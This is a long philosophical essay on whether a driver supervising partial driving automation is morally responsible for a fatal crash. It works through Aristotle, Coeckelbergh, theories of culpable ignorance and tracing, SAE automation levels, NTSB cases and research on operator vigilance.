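# Knowledge and social relations as conditions of responsibility, and how automated driving weakens them

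## What responsibility requires, and what driving automation changes

Whether someone is morally responsible for a road crash depends on the harm and on what that person could do and know. Philosophers have long held that people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. Some add a social requirement that the person stand in some relation to those the action may harm and see them as people who matter. Driving automation, which takes over some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating for long stretches, affects all three requirements because it changes what the person in the driver's seat does, notices and expects. In *Responsibility and the Moral Phenomenology of Using Self-Driving Cars*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2016) argued that cars already make the knowledge and social requirements hard to meet, and that automation makes them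 even harder to meet.

### An invented crash

In a hypothetical case, a driver is supervising a car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself at 100 km/h on a motorway. Just as a stalled car with a man standing behind it comes into view 150 metres ahead, she looks down at the screen for four seconds to change the music. The system does not detect the obstacle, and her car hits and kills the man.

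At 100 km/h a car covers almost 28 metres a second, so it travels 111 metres during the four seconds, and 39 remain when she looks up. According to the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads*, an average family car at that speed needs 98 metres to stop on a dry road, 42 while the driver reacts and 56 while the brakes work. On a wet road it needs 122. Had she been watching from the start, she would have stopped with 52 metres to spare in the dry and 28 in the wet. After the four seconds she could not brake in time, since the car covers more than 39 metres while an average driver reacts. She could have looked away for just under two seconds on a dry road, or one second on a wet one, and still stopped in time. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances* states the assumptions behind these figures, including a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, and a driver whose mind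 has drifted may well take longer. So the driver made no error in handling the car, but she did not know that the man was there, and by the time she could have known, it was too late to brake.

Crashes much like this invented one happen. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined two from early 2024. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how a Ford travelling at 74.7 miles (120 km) per hour in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its system braked or steered. A car just ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time, so a driver who was watching could have avoided the Honda. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond, due to distraction,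 probably by the navigation system, and overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect the stationary car as a contributing factor. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford of the same model killed two men who were outside their stopped cars, as WTOP News reported in *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026). The invented case leaves out the alcohol and speeding that complicate the real crashes in order to isolate the driver's ignorance of the man.

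### Exercising and ascribing, for and to

People use "responsible" in at least two senses when they talk about such a crash. The driver *exercises* responsibility when she drives with due care for what she does and whom it affects. Other people *ascribe* responsibility to her when they judge, usually afterwards, that she is responsible for what happened. Drivers often fail to exercise responsibility without being held responsible. For example, nobody will ascribe responsibility to a driver who looks at a screen for four seconds on an empty road. But people do blame a drunk driver, even though he is in no state to drive with care. An obstacle to exercising responsibility therefore need not be an obstacle to ascribing it. This distinction matters below because Coeckelbergh states his conditions for both at once.

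He also separates responsibility *for* from responsibility *to*. The driver is responsible for her driving, and perhaps for the death. She is responsible to the man on the road, to anyone in her car, and to those who may later ask her to account for herself. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, his later work with the philosopher Janina Loh (Coeckelbergh and Loh, 2020), divides the "to" further. It describes the traditional concept of responsibility as having five parts: someone who bears it, something it is about, an authority who may demand an answer, an addressee whom the matter affects, and the standards that apply. Its example is a thief who answers for a stolen book, to a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code. In the invented crash, the driver might answer for the man's death, to a court, towards the man himself, under traffic law, though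 the man can no longer ask for an answer.

Coeckelbergh and Loh add that responsibility comes in degrees because the abilities it depends on do. Degrees of responsibility suit a half-attentive driver better than a plain yes or no. They also argue that the traditional concept is too closely tied to the properties of a single human agent, and they want to replace it with a thoroughly social one. Coeckelbergh is more conservative in his 2016 paper, where he keeps the classical conditions and adds to them.

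### Control and knowledge

The classical conditions of responsibility come from book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. He argues that voluntary actions are the ones that deserve praise and blame. An action is involuntary if it happens under compulsion, as when a wind carries someone off, or because of ignorance. A voluntary action therefore originates in the agent, "he being aware of the particular circumstances of the action". Modern writers call these two requirements the control condition and the epistemic condition (from the Greek word for knowledge).

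Control is fairly easy to establish in the invented case. The system was steering, but the driver could have braked or steered at any moment. Aristotle holds that anyone who is able to act is also able to refrain, and vice versa, so in that sense her failure to brake was up to her.

The epistemic condition is harder. Aristotle lists what a person may fail to know: what he is doing, what or whom he is acting on, and sometimes what instrument he is using, to what end he acts, and how he acts (for example, gently or violently). His examples include Merope, who mistook her son for an enemy, and a man who let off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. The driver was ignorant of at least two of these things. She did not know whom she was acting on, or that her instrument, the car, would fail to detect a stationary obstacle. If instead she had thought it acceptable to read a screen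 at 100 km/h, that would be ignorance of a general rule, for which Aristotle thinks people deserve blame rather than pardon.

Aristotle does not treat the condition as excusing all ignorance, so being unaware of the man would not be enough to excuse her. He observes that lawgivers punish people for ignorance that comes from carelessness, because they could have taken care. Theories of culpable ignorance address when ignorance is itself a fault in this way, and they differ on how far back the fault must lie.

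Aristotle's two conditions are a reasonable place to start in judging responsibility for a road death, because most later accounts keep some version of them. But they are at most necessary for responsibility in the full moral sense, since he allows that children and animals also act voluntarily. He is also largely interested in virtue, and Bobzien, in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, argues that explaining how agents can be responsible for the consequences of their actions, in particular for their own characters, is a secondary purpose of these chapters.

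### What each level of automation asks of the human

How much the person in the driver's seat controls, and how much she has to know, depends on the kind of automation. The usual classification has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, explains in plain words what the human has to do at each level.

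| Level | What the features do | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warn or help for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steer, or else brake and accelerate | Drive, and supervise the feature constantly |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steer, brake and accelerate | Supervise constantly, and step in whenever safety requires it |
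| 3, conditional driving automation | Drive under limited conditions, for instance in a traffic jam | Take over when the feature requests it |
| 4, high driving automation | Drive under limited conditions, as a local driverless taxi does | Nothing while the feature is on |
| 5, full driving automation | Drive everywhere in all conditions | Nothing |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is driving, in PAVE's words, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". From Level 3 up, she is not driving while the feature is on, even if she sits behind the wheel.

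A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in town. The levels also describe the role a person is meant to have under the design, whatever that person actually does. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on, and who "still has the role of driver" while neglecting it. The invented driver, at Level 2, therefore still had the role of driver throughout her four seconds at the screen. But the engineering taxonomy does not establish whether people can do what Level 2 requires hour after hour, which is a question for psychology, or how much blame someone deserves for failing to do it.

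Private buyers mostly deal with supervised automation. WTOP News noted in March 2026 that no fully autonomous vehicles were on sale to the American public. Most people who encounter driverless vehicles do so as taxi passengers or as other road users.

### Coeckelbergh's argument

Coeckelbergh first published on the subject in a five-page conference paper, which he called a preliminary reflection (Coeckelbergh 2014, in *Responsibility, Robots, and Humans*). He gave the full argument in a 2016 article, where he complained that writers on the ethics of self-driving cars tended to imagine a crash from above and ask whom the car should hit. Coeckelbergh instead used phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view, to ask what the situation is like for the people in it and whether that experience leaves them able to meet the conditions of responsibility.

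He begins by reading the epistemic condition of responsibility broadly. To know what she is doing at the wheel, a driver must know the road and the traffic as well as how to work the car, since she cannot respond to what she does not know. He then adds a social-relational condition. He holds that all responsibility is responsibility to someone, drawing on legal theorists who understand it as answerability, or being open to a demand for reasons. So there must be a morally relevant relation between the agent and the other person, and the agent must perceive it. A shared humanity is enough to ground a duty not to harm, and being someone's passenger, relative or fellow road user brings further duties.

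Coeckelbergh supports the new condition with two examples. In the first, a person wearing a disguise that hides that she is human lies on a dark, foggy road, and a driver runs her over. He says the driver could not exercise responsibility, and we cannot ascribe it to the driver. In the second, someone looks at a person and sees a "monster" or a piece of "dirt", and so cannot exercise responsibility towards that person.

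The foggy road does not seem to need a new condition, because Aristotle's list already includes ignorance of whom one is acting on. The person who sees others as dirt is a more telling example, because he may know that a human being stands in front of him. He is unlikely to act carefully toward someone he sees that way. But if his way of seeing also excused him, contempt would be a defence, and few people would accept that. Coeckelbergh applies his conclusion from this example only to exercising responsibility, although he goes on to require all the conditions for both exercising and ascribing it. The social-relational condition looks strongest as a claim about what careful action requires. Whether it is also a condition of blame depends on which theory of answerability one accepts.

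Coeckelbergh argues that ordinary cars already strain both conditions. A driver commands far more power than a human body has, and he doubts that anyone can have a morally adequate awareness of the surroundings at 100 miles an hour. Much of driving skill is tacit, so drivers often cannot explain what they know how to do, and in an emergency they have no time for moral reasoning. A driver may know that cars are dangerous in general without knowing the danger she is in now. Other drivers are hidden inside their vehicles, so their cars seem to act by themselves, and it is hard to feel responsible to a car. He finds some hope in the habit of seeing cars as "cute" or "aggressive", as though they were animals.

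Part of this argument proves too much. If drivers failed the epistemic condition whenever they had no time to reason, hardly any would be responsible for hitting someone in an emergency. Coeckelbergh says the Aristotelian account is in trouble here, but Aristotle can reply. He counts acts done on the spur of the moment as voluntary, though not chosen, and holds that we perceive particular facts rather than deliberate about them. He requires the agent to be aware of the circumstances, and a skilled driver who brakes for a pedestrian without thinking is aware of them. The argument can still rest on the worry that at speed, and with people out of sight inside their cars, drivers may fail to see what or whom they are dealing with.

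The third premise concerns the user of a self-driving car, who stops being a driver and becomes a passenger. She does not control the car, does not really know what it is doing, need not watch the road, and eventually loses her driving skill. Passengers are not responsible for what a driver does, so she can neither exercise responsibility for the driving nor have it ascribed to her. Coeckelbergh explicitly assumes here that all agency has passed to the machine. This describes SAE Levels 4 and 5, where the conclusion is hard to dispute for the driving itself, but it leaves open whether the user is responsible for setting out in such a car at all. Coeckelbergh grants that a general awareness of the risk may give people some responsibility, but he thinks such awareness falls well short of knowing the particular situation.

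Coeckelbergh allows that the machine that replaces the driver may have control. He denies that it knows what it is doing, because knowing seems to him to require consciousness. For the same reason, he denies that it can recognise anyone as a person or feel responsible to them. He offers little argument for this. Someone who counts reliable detection and response as knowledge would reject his claim about knowing, though perhaps not his claim about recognising others. If both claims are right, the machine has control but nobody meets all the conditions of responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

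The last premise concerns people outside the car. Coeckelbergh argues that a human driver who meets a self-driving car sees a machine where another driver used to be, so the relation on which responsibility-to depends is missing altogether. She also cannot easily tell what the machine "intends", because it may process the scene differently from her. As a result, she no longer fully knows what she is doing, since that depends on what the other vehicle will do next. Coeckelbergh considers the reply that people might adapt, but calls it very uncertain. He says less about the people who are often inside a self-driving car, to whom other drivers plainly still owe care, whatever they feel towards the machine.

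### Two qualifications, and what kind of argument it is

Coeckelbergh admits that this picture may be too bleak. One reason is that a human in a partly automated car may still do some of the perceiving and judging that responsibility requires. But he does not expect this to be easy, because people who no longer drive all the time may lose skill and pay less attention. They may then fail to see what matters in a situation, or to see others as others, even when they are driving.

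His other reason is that people may see the car as a *quasi-other*, a machine they treat as if it were someone. Human drivers might then feel some responsibility towards it and take more care around it. But the car could at best act as if it recognised them in return, and drivers would find it no easier to tell what it was about to do.

The invented case falls under the qualification about partial automation, because the driver had control and a duty to watch. Coeckelbergh's argument therefore helps in judging her only through its claim that supervising a machine weakens attention, a side point he makes in a few lines. He returned to it the same year, after Joshua Brown died in a Tesla that drove under a trailer with its Autopilot system on. In a short essay for Philosophie.ch (2016), he asked whether people can stay attentive when an autopilot does the steering and whether they will trust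 it too much, but he didn't answer either question.

Coeckelbergh's argument rests on reflection about what driving and being driven are like. He ran no experiments and observed no drivers, and he ends by calling for more research into what happens to human experience. Only argument can settle whether responsibility requires perceiving others as others, because that is a question about the concept. But researchers can test whether supervisors stop watching, whether drivers fail to see people inside cars, and whether pedestrians can tell what a driverless vehicle will do. His claims on these factual questions are conjectures, some of them plausible.

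Anyone judging the hypothetical crash needs both kinds of answers. The questions have a natural order because each answer affects how much the later questions matter.

1. What did the driver have to know about the road ahead and about her car's limits, and was it her own fault that she did not know it?
2. How much could she be expected to notice, given what supervising a machine does to attention?
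3. To whom does she answer for the man's death, and does it matter that she never perceived him as a person?
4. How far do cars, with or without drivers, change the way people on the road perceive and deal with one another?
5. What can anyone establish afterwards about where she was looking, what the system was doing and what she understood?
6. If she does not bear all of the responsibility, which other person or company has to answer?
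7. Where are those who judge her likely to go wrong?

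## What the driver had to know, and when not knowing is a fault

The driver in the invented crash did not know the man was there when she hit him. She did not kill him on purpose, but most people would still blame her for something. Whether they would be right depends on which facts she needed to be aware of, how she needed to be aware of them, and when being unaware is her own fault. Philosophers used to think these questions were easy compared with free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), that changed over roughly two decades, starting in the late 1990s. One reason was an argument that, if sound, excuses nearly everyone who does harm without realising it, including most careless drivers.

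### Four things she might need to be aware of

In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. Before blaming John, one might want to know whether he was aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives.

John knows that he is pressing a button, but if he takes it for a light switch, he does not know that he is starting a treadmill, and that is the description that matters. The driver's act also has several true descriptions. She knew that she was changing the music, which is innocent. She did not know that she was driving at a man, which would be monstrous to do knowingly. A third description, between these two in seriousness, is that she was taking her eyes off a motorway at 100 km/h while nobody else watched it. She knew that, or would have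 said so if asked, though she probably did not know that it would take four seconds.

Philosophers understand awareness of an act's moral significance in two ways. On the more demanding reading, a driver must believe that what she is doing is wrong. On the other, she need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, even if she doesn't think they do. A driver whose friends all change the music while driving may never have thought it wrong, but she still knows that she cannot see who is on the road while she is looking at a screen.

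Most writers require only that the driver could reasonably have foreseen the harmful consequences, not that she actually foresaw them. She did not know that this man would die, but any driver can foresee that looking away might cause a collision.

Philosophers disagree about whether she must also have believed that she had an alternative. Neil Levy thinks she must. Carolina Sartorio argues that someone who believes she has no alternative can still be blameworthy if that belief plays no part in her decision. The dispute makes no difference to this driver, who plainly believed that she could leave the music alone. It matters more for a driver whose mind drifts, since she does not notice that there is anything to choose.

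Her ignorance about the car may excuse her more than her ignorance of the man. Someone who looks away is likely to miss a person ahead, so not seeing the man hardly excuses looking away. But if she believed the car would brake for anything in its path, she believed looking away was safe. She was then unaware of both the risk and what made her act wrong, and we have to ask how she came to believe this about a system she was supposed to supervise.

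### How she had to be aware of them

The awareness that responsibility requires seems to be true belief, which can fall short of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Dorfman puts what he takes for arsenic into his wife's tea, and she dies. The powder is arsenic, but he bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so he had no good reason to believe that it was. He therefore did not know that he was poisoning her, but he is just as blameworthy as if he had known.

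The same goes for a driver who read in an anonymous online comment that her system misses stopped cars, and believed it. Her evidence was poor, but after the crash she could hardly defend herself by saying that she had only believed it, not known it. Some philosophers require the belief to be reasonable as well as true. Others, including Michael Zimmerman, do not require even truth, because they think people incur blame by acting against what they believe morality requires. On that view, a driver who looks at her screen on an empty road, convinced that this is wrong, is blameworthy even if it is morally acceptable.

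A more important dispute for drivers is whether a person must have the belief in mind at the time. Philosophers call a belief *occurrent* if the person is consciously thinking it, and *dispositional* if she holds it without thinking it, in the way most drivers believe that tyres can burst. Zimmerman holds that only occurrent beliefs count. He argues that a person cannot act on a belief, or in defiance of it, without having it in mind. A belief she is not thinking of therefore plays no part in her reasons, and only a belief that plays such a part can make her culpable.

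His opponents reply that people act all the time for reasons that include beliefs they aren't thinking about. Someone who goes to the park because he needs a break also believes that the park is pleasant and that his friends often go there, and these beliefs help explain his choice even though he doesn't think about them. His opponents add that a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy. They also argue that if only occurrent beliefs (those consciously in mind) counted, people could avoid blame by deliberately not thinking.

 

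The dispute matters a great deal for driving, because skilled drivers consciously think about very little of what they know. If only occurrent beliefs count, a driver who is thinking only about the next song has an excuse because she is not thinking about the road. Zimmerman allows one possible exception, for wrongs people commit out of routine or habit, which may include changing the music while driving. Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, finds the exception too narrow. He describes a normally truthful husband who, in a rush, tells his wife something he knows is false without thinking of it as lying. The lie is out of character, so habit does not explain it, yet few people would excuse him.

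Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foreseeable harm must be. On the strict view, the driver must have been able to foresee exactly the kind of harm that occurred. On the looser view, it is enough that the driver could foresee that someone might get hurt. The strict view would excuse almost every careless driver, since crashes rarely happen in a predictable way. But the looser view needs a limit, because every driver knows that driving can kill.

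Timpe argues that the worse a harm would be, the less likely it has to be before a person must take it into account. He compares two jugglers in a busy station who are equally unlikely to drop anything. Alvin juggles watches he has borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. Bertha has to take the risk of a drop far more seriously. A driver who looks at a screen to change the music at 100 km/h resembles Bertha, because the possible harm is a death, even if it is unlikely on any one occasion. The driver could also change the music later.

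### The argument that nearly everyone has an excuse

Zimmerman, in 1997, and Rosen, in 2004, both started from the common view that ignorance excuses a person unless it is their own fault, and reached a surprising conclusion by roughly the following argument.

1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is blameworthy for it only if her ignorance is culpable.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so ignorance is culpable only if it results from something the person earlier did or failed to do, such as throwing away a manual unread. Philosophers call this earlier step a *benighting act*.
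3. She must be blameworthy for the benighting act too. So either she knew at the time that it was wrong, or she was culpably ignorant of that.
4. If she was culpably ignorant, her ignorance must result from a still earlier benighting act, to which the same test applies.
5. The series can end only with an act that she performed while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered.
6. Therefore all blame rests on knowing wrongdoing, either in the act itself or somewhere in its history.

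Philosophers call such knowing wrongdoing *akratic*. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, defines an akratic action as one that a person performs while believing they should act differently. People who accept the argument are called volitionists.

Suppose the driver did not know that her car could fail to detect a stalled vehicle, because she had skipped the manual's chapter on the system's limits. She was tired, and it never occurred to her that the chapter mattered. Even if she ought to have read it, the volitionist has to ask why its importance never occurred to her. On this view, she is to blame for her ignorance of the car only if she at some point thought "I ought to find out" and decided not to.

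Zimmerman concludes that people are blameworthy much less often than we suppose, because such moments are rare. He calls the view "pretty radical". Rosen concludes that we can never be confident that anyone is blameworthy, and should therefore suspend judgement. He argues that minds are opaque, and that someone who seems to act against her better judgement may have talked herself out of that judgement just beforehand.

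In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) considers this claim about evidence the weakest part of Rosen's case. He writes that he often knows perfectly well that he should not be eating a large bowl of chocolate ice cream, even while he eats it. Guilt felt during the act is good evidence of akrasia, though not proof. A driver who feels a twinge of guilt as she reaches for the screen knows that she should not be doing it. Other people will find it harder to establish that she felt guilty, particularly after a death, when she has good reason to remember the moment differently. But difficulty in particular cases does not show that nobody can ever know whether an act was akratic.

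Rosen also extends the argument from facts to morality. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen, 2003) defends the principle that someone who acts from moral ignorance is culpable only if the ignorance is itself culpable. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999) gives the example of a Sumerian lord who trades in slaves at a time when nobody has ever objected to slavery. Rosen does not blame him, because it would have taken a moral genius to see that this was wrong. Aristotle, by contrast, blames people for ignorance of general rules. Rosen's excuse for the lord is weaker for a driver who sincerely thinks it acceptable to read a screen at 100 km/h, because it is easy to see why that is wrong.

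### Four ways to resist the argument

Most philosophers who discuss the argument think that it must go wrong somewhere, and they have attacked different premises.

The most cautious critics hold a weakened internalism. They accept that blame requires awareness, and deny only that the person must consciously believe her act is wrong overall. Some count dispositional beliefs, which she holds without having them in mind at the time. Others accept a weaker thought, such as that the act is risky. Philip Robichaud's example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, is a driver who thinks it would be good to check her brake lights but does not feel obliged to, and drives off without checking. The lights fail and someone dies. Robichaud holds that she can be blameworthy, because she had enough reason to check and could have acted on it.

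Levy objects that if a person's reasons permitted either choice, trivial influences would settle which one she made, and we cannot reasonably expect people to do what depends on chance. He also argues, against those who count dispositional beliefs, that we can reasonably expect only what a person could do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason explicitly from a belief she is not thinking of. This second objection seems too strong for driving. Skilled drivers brake for pedestrians without explicit reasoning, and other people reasonably expect them to.

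**Epistemic vice.** FitzPatrick agrees that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, but denies that this must go back to a knowing wrong. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely believes that his methods are permissible. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for his ignorance because one could reasonably have expected him to learn better, given that nothing in his abilities or surroundings made this unreasonably hard and that he failed to do so through vices such as arrogance and laziness. FitzPatrick still requires some knowledge for blame. Potter knows from business that he should test his beliefs against other opinions, but he fails to apply this to his morals. Similarly, a driver may know that she should learn a machine's limits before relying on it, but be too complacent to apply this to her car.

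James Montmarquet goes further, holding that people can be directly to blame for the beliefs themselves. He compares forming a belief carefully to whistling carefully, where a person controls both the care and the whistling. Zimmerman replies that believing, unlike whistling, is a state rather than an action, though it may result from care.

Levy's main criticism of FitzPatrick is that Potter does not regard his vices as vices. By his own standards he has no reason to change, so he could do better only by accident, and it is unreasonable to expect that of him. The criticism is weaker when applied to a driver who dismisses a safety warning, because she usually accepts that such warnings are worth heeding and so has a reason of her own to read this one.

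**Quality of will.** A third group of philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert, think blame depends on whether an act expresses too little regard for other people. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for him whether or not he thinks slavery is wrong, so on this view he is blameworthy even if his moral ignorance is not his fault. These philosophers therefore reject the premise that people who don't know they are doing wrong are blameworthy only if they are to blame for their ignorance, at least when the ignorance is moral. In Arpaly's best-known example, which concerns praise, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is wrong. She thinks he deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity.

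FitzPatrick and Levy object that this separates blame from what anyone could reasonably have expected of the person. Talbert accepts the separation and sees nothing unfair in blaming someone who knowingly and deliberately harmed us. But the driver did not knowingly harm anyone. Most quality-of-will theorists require awareness of the facts, so they cannot say she showed contempt for a man she had not seen, and have to look instead at her attitude to whoever might have been on the road. Angela Smith is an exception, because she thinks failing to notice or remember something, such as a friend's birthday, can itself reveal that a person cares too little.

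**Capacity views.** George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller depart furthest from the argument. They hold that a person can be to blame even if she was unaware of the facts, as long as she should and could have been aware of them. In Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute there keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. She meant no harm, and leaving the dog for a few minutes seemed safe, but she still seems to be to blame.

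Critics doubt that capacity theorists can explain why Alessandra is at fault for forgetting. Sher answers that her forgetting arose from her own psychology, for instance her concern for her children. Smith and Levy reply that a person can cause a lapse without being at fault for it. Levy adds that people don't notice or remember things at will, so expecting Alessandra to remember is expecting a lucky accident.

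It is also hard to say when someone has a capacity that she fails to use. Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look at whether she used it on similar past occasions, and Sher at whether she would use it in a range of similar situations. Automation makes it harder to judge which situations count as similar. The driver may have spotted hundreds of stalled cars while steering, but this does not establish that she can spot them equally well while a machine steers.

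### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

On several of these theories, a person is to blame for an unwitting act if it can be traced to an earlier choice. In Aristotle's classic example, lawgivers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender had the power not to get drunk and his drunkenness caused his ignorance. Timpe makes the same point about a driver so drunk that he cannot avoid a pedestrian. If only the moment of the collision counted, the driver would have an excuse, which is a serious problem for any theory that implies it.

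The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that tracing works less often than people think. He assumes that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time. He describes Jeff, who at fifteen sets out to become a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. Decades later, Jeff is an obnoxious manager who lays people off without noticing that he is humiliating them. He seems to be to blame. But he chose to become a jerk at fifteen, when he could not have foreseen that he would one day lay anyone off.

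John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply, in a passage Timpe quotes, that Vargas describes the outcome too narrowly. The fifteen-year-old could not have foreseen firing these employees on that day and in that manner, and perhaps could not have foreseen firing anyone. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough foresight for him to be responsible.

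They say something similar about another of Vargas's characters, Paulina, who takes her small son to a park in Florida and freezes in terror when an alligator attacks him. If she is to blame at all, it is for not finding out about the local wildlife before the trip. A driver who uses a new automated system on the motorway without learning its limits is in much the same position.

Volitionists trace the driver's blame to an earlier choice only if she had direct control over it, it caused her ignorance, it was wrong, and she is blameworthy for it. Other theorists can use the same test with a less demanding view of what makes her blameworthy.

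*Buying the system* is a poor candidate. She controlled the purchase, but there is normally nothing wrong with buying a lawful driving aid, and she could foresee a death from it only in the way any car buyer can. It would be different if she had bought it so she could watch films on the motorway.

Ignoring a warning is a better example. Suppose the car had displayed a message that morning that it might not brake for stopped vehicles, and the driver had dismissed it unread. That would explain why she didn't know the car's limits, but not why she didn't know about the man. It also matters what she would have done if she had read the message. Timpe borrows from Thomas Aquinas the case of a hunter who shoots at what he thinks is a deer and kills an enemy he would gladly have shot anyway. The hunter's ignorance made no difference to what he did, so it does not excuse him. If the driver would have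 looked at the screen even after reading the warning, her ignorance of the car's limits does not excuse her either. If she would have kept watching the road, dismissing the warning contributed to the death, and she is to blame for that if she should have read it.

*Touching the screen* is the strongest candidate. She had control over it, it directly caused her not to see the man, and it conflicted with her role of supervising throughout. Vargas's objection has little force here, because the harm followed within seconds and was of a kind that any driver can foresee. The road looked clear when she decided to look down, but drivers have to keep watching because a clear road may not stay clear. The five positions differ on whether she was blameworthy for touching the screen.

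### A driver who looked away, and one whose mind wandered

In a variant of the case, a second driver is in the same car on the same road. She never touches the screen and her eyes are on the road, but her thoughts have drifted unintentionally to a conversation at work. She notices the stalled car only when it is 39 metres away, and the man dies, as in the first case.

| Position | The driver who looked at the screen | The driver whose mind wandered |
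|---|---|---|
| Volitionism | Blameworthy only if she consciously thought it wrong to look down, or if her ignorance goes back to another knowing wrong | Excused, unless her drifting goes back to a knowing wrong |
| Weakened internalism | Blameworthy if she believed, even without thinking it, that looking away was dangerous | Excused, unless she had been aware that she might drift off and carried on regardless |
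| Epistemic vice | Blameworthy if complacency or overconfidence kept her from learning the car's limits or watching the road | Excused, unless such a vice led her to disregard the danger of drifting |
| Quality of will | Blameworthy if she knew the risk and cared too little about the people it threatened | Excused on Talbert's view; blameworthy on Smith's if the lapse shows that she cared too little |
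| Capacity views | Blameworthy, because she should and could have been watching | Blameworthy if she could have noticed the man and nothing serious prevented her |

All five positions allow for blaming the first driver, though volitionists set a condition she may well not meet. Most of them would blame an ordinary driver who believes that looking away is dangerous but does it anyway for the sake of a song. The verdict is fairly secure because it does not depend on which theory is right. It is least secure if she sincerely and reasonably believed that the car would stop by itself.

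These theorists disagree about the second driver. Only capacity theorists can readily blame her without finding an earlier fault, though Smith may be an ally. She was negligent in the usual philosophical sense, meaning that she ran a risk she should have noticed but did not, whereas a reckless person is aware of the risk she takes. Negligence is puzzling because a knowing choice normally connects a wrongdoer to her wrong, and the second driver made no such choice. Volitionists conclude that negligent people are blameworthy only if their negligence results from a wrong they did knowingly, while capacity theorists conclude that choice is not the only thing that connects people to what they do.

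Levy's objection to capacity views is especially strong in her case. To bring her attention back, she would have to realise that it had wandered, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy holds that realising this is not under her voluntary control. Rudy-Hiller changed his view in 2019, partly in response to this kind of worry, and now requires that the person be aware of the risk of a lapse and know how to prevent it. Someone in unfamiliar circumstances may not know that she needs to make a special effort, and is entitled to rely on her mind working as it usually does.

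On this revised view, much depends on the second driver's experience. She has an excuse if this is her first long journey with the system and she has had no warning that supervising it might dull her attention. She has no excuse if she has noticed her attention drifting on earlier journeys and knows that switching the system off would help. This distinction seems fair, but it brings the capacity view close to tracing, because we are really blaming the experienced driver for failing to take precautions while she was still alert.

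In his 1999 notes, Rosen distinguishes ordinary from maximal prudence. A walker who strays onto private land is not negligent for failing to check the boundaries at the municipal office beforehand, if he kept a reasonable lookout for signs. People have to do what morality requires of someone in their circumstances, which is less than everything they could do. Rosen also considers a careful driver who hurts someone on foot without being at fault. The driver may feel terrible about it, perhaps rightly, but Rosen thinks nobody else ought to hold the injury against him.

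The rules for partial automation require the driver to supervise constantly. If ordinary careful people can do that, the second driver fell short of ordinary prudence. Timpe tentatively suggests a similar test: ignorance is culpable only if most people in relevantly similar circumstances would have known. But if most careful people's minds drift after an hour of watching a machine steer, unbroken attention looks more like maximal prudence, and it is much harder to blame her for missing the man.

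## How supervising a machine reduces what a driver knows

The question of whether careful people can keep watch over a machine is older than driving automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised it in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about industrial plants where computers did most of the controlling and human operators monitored them. She argued that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. People are left mostly to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. An operator who rarely controls the plant is poorly prepared for this, because her skills fade from disuse, she has only a rough idea of what the plant has been doing, and she has to step in just when something unusual is happening. Citing laboratory research on vigilance, Bainbridge added that even a highly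 motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

Partial automation gives this job to ordinary drivers, who have less training than plant operators and, at 100 km/h, only seconds to act. Research on drivers supports Bainbridge's worry about attention fairly well. There is much less evidence about skill, and the best crash statistics do not show that partly automated cars crash more often.

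### What drivers do while the car steers

The most recent evidence comes from naturalistic studies, which record people's ordinary driving with cameras and sensors. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) examined how often and for how long drivers did other things at the wheel. They concluded that drivers tend to shift their attention away from driving when the automation is on. Drivers who had never used such a system also took longer over tasks on the central screen and instrument panel than experienced users did. Practice may therefore shorten a task like changing the music, but it could also make drivers more willing to attempt it.

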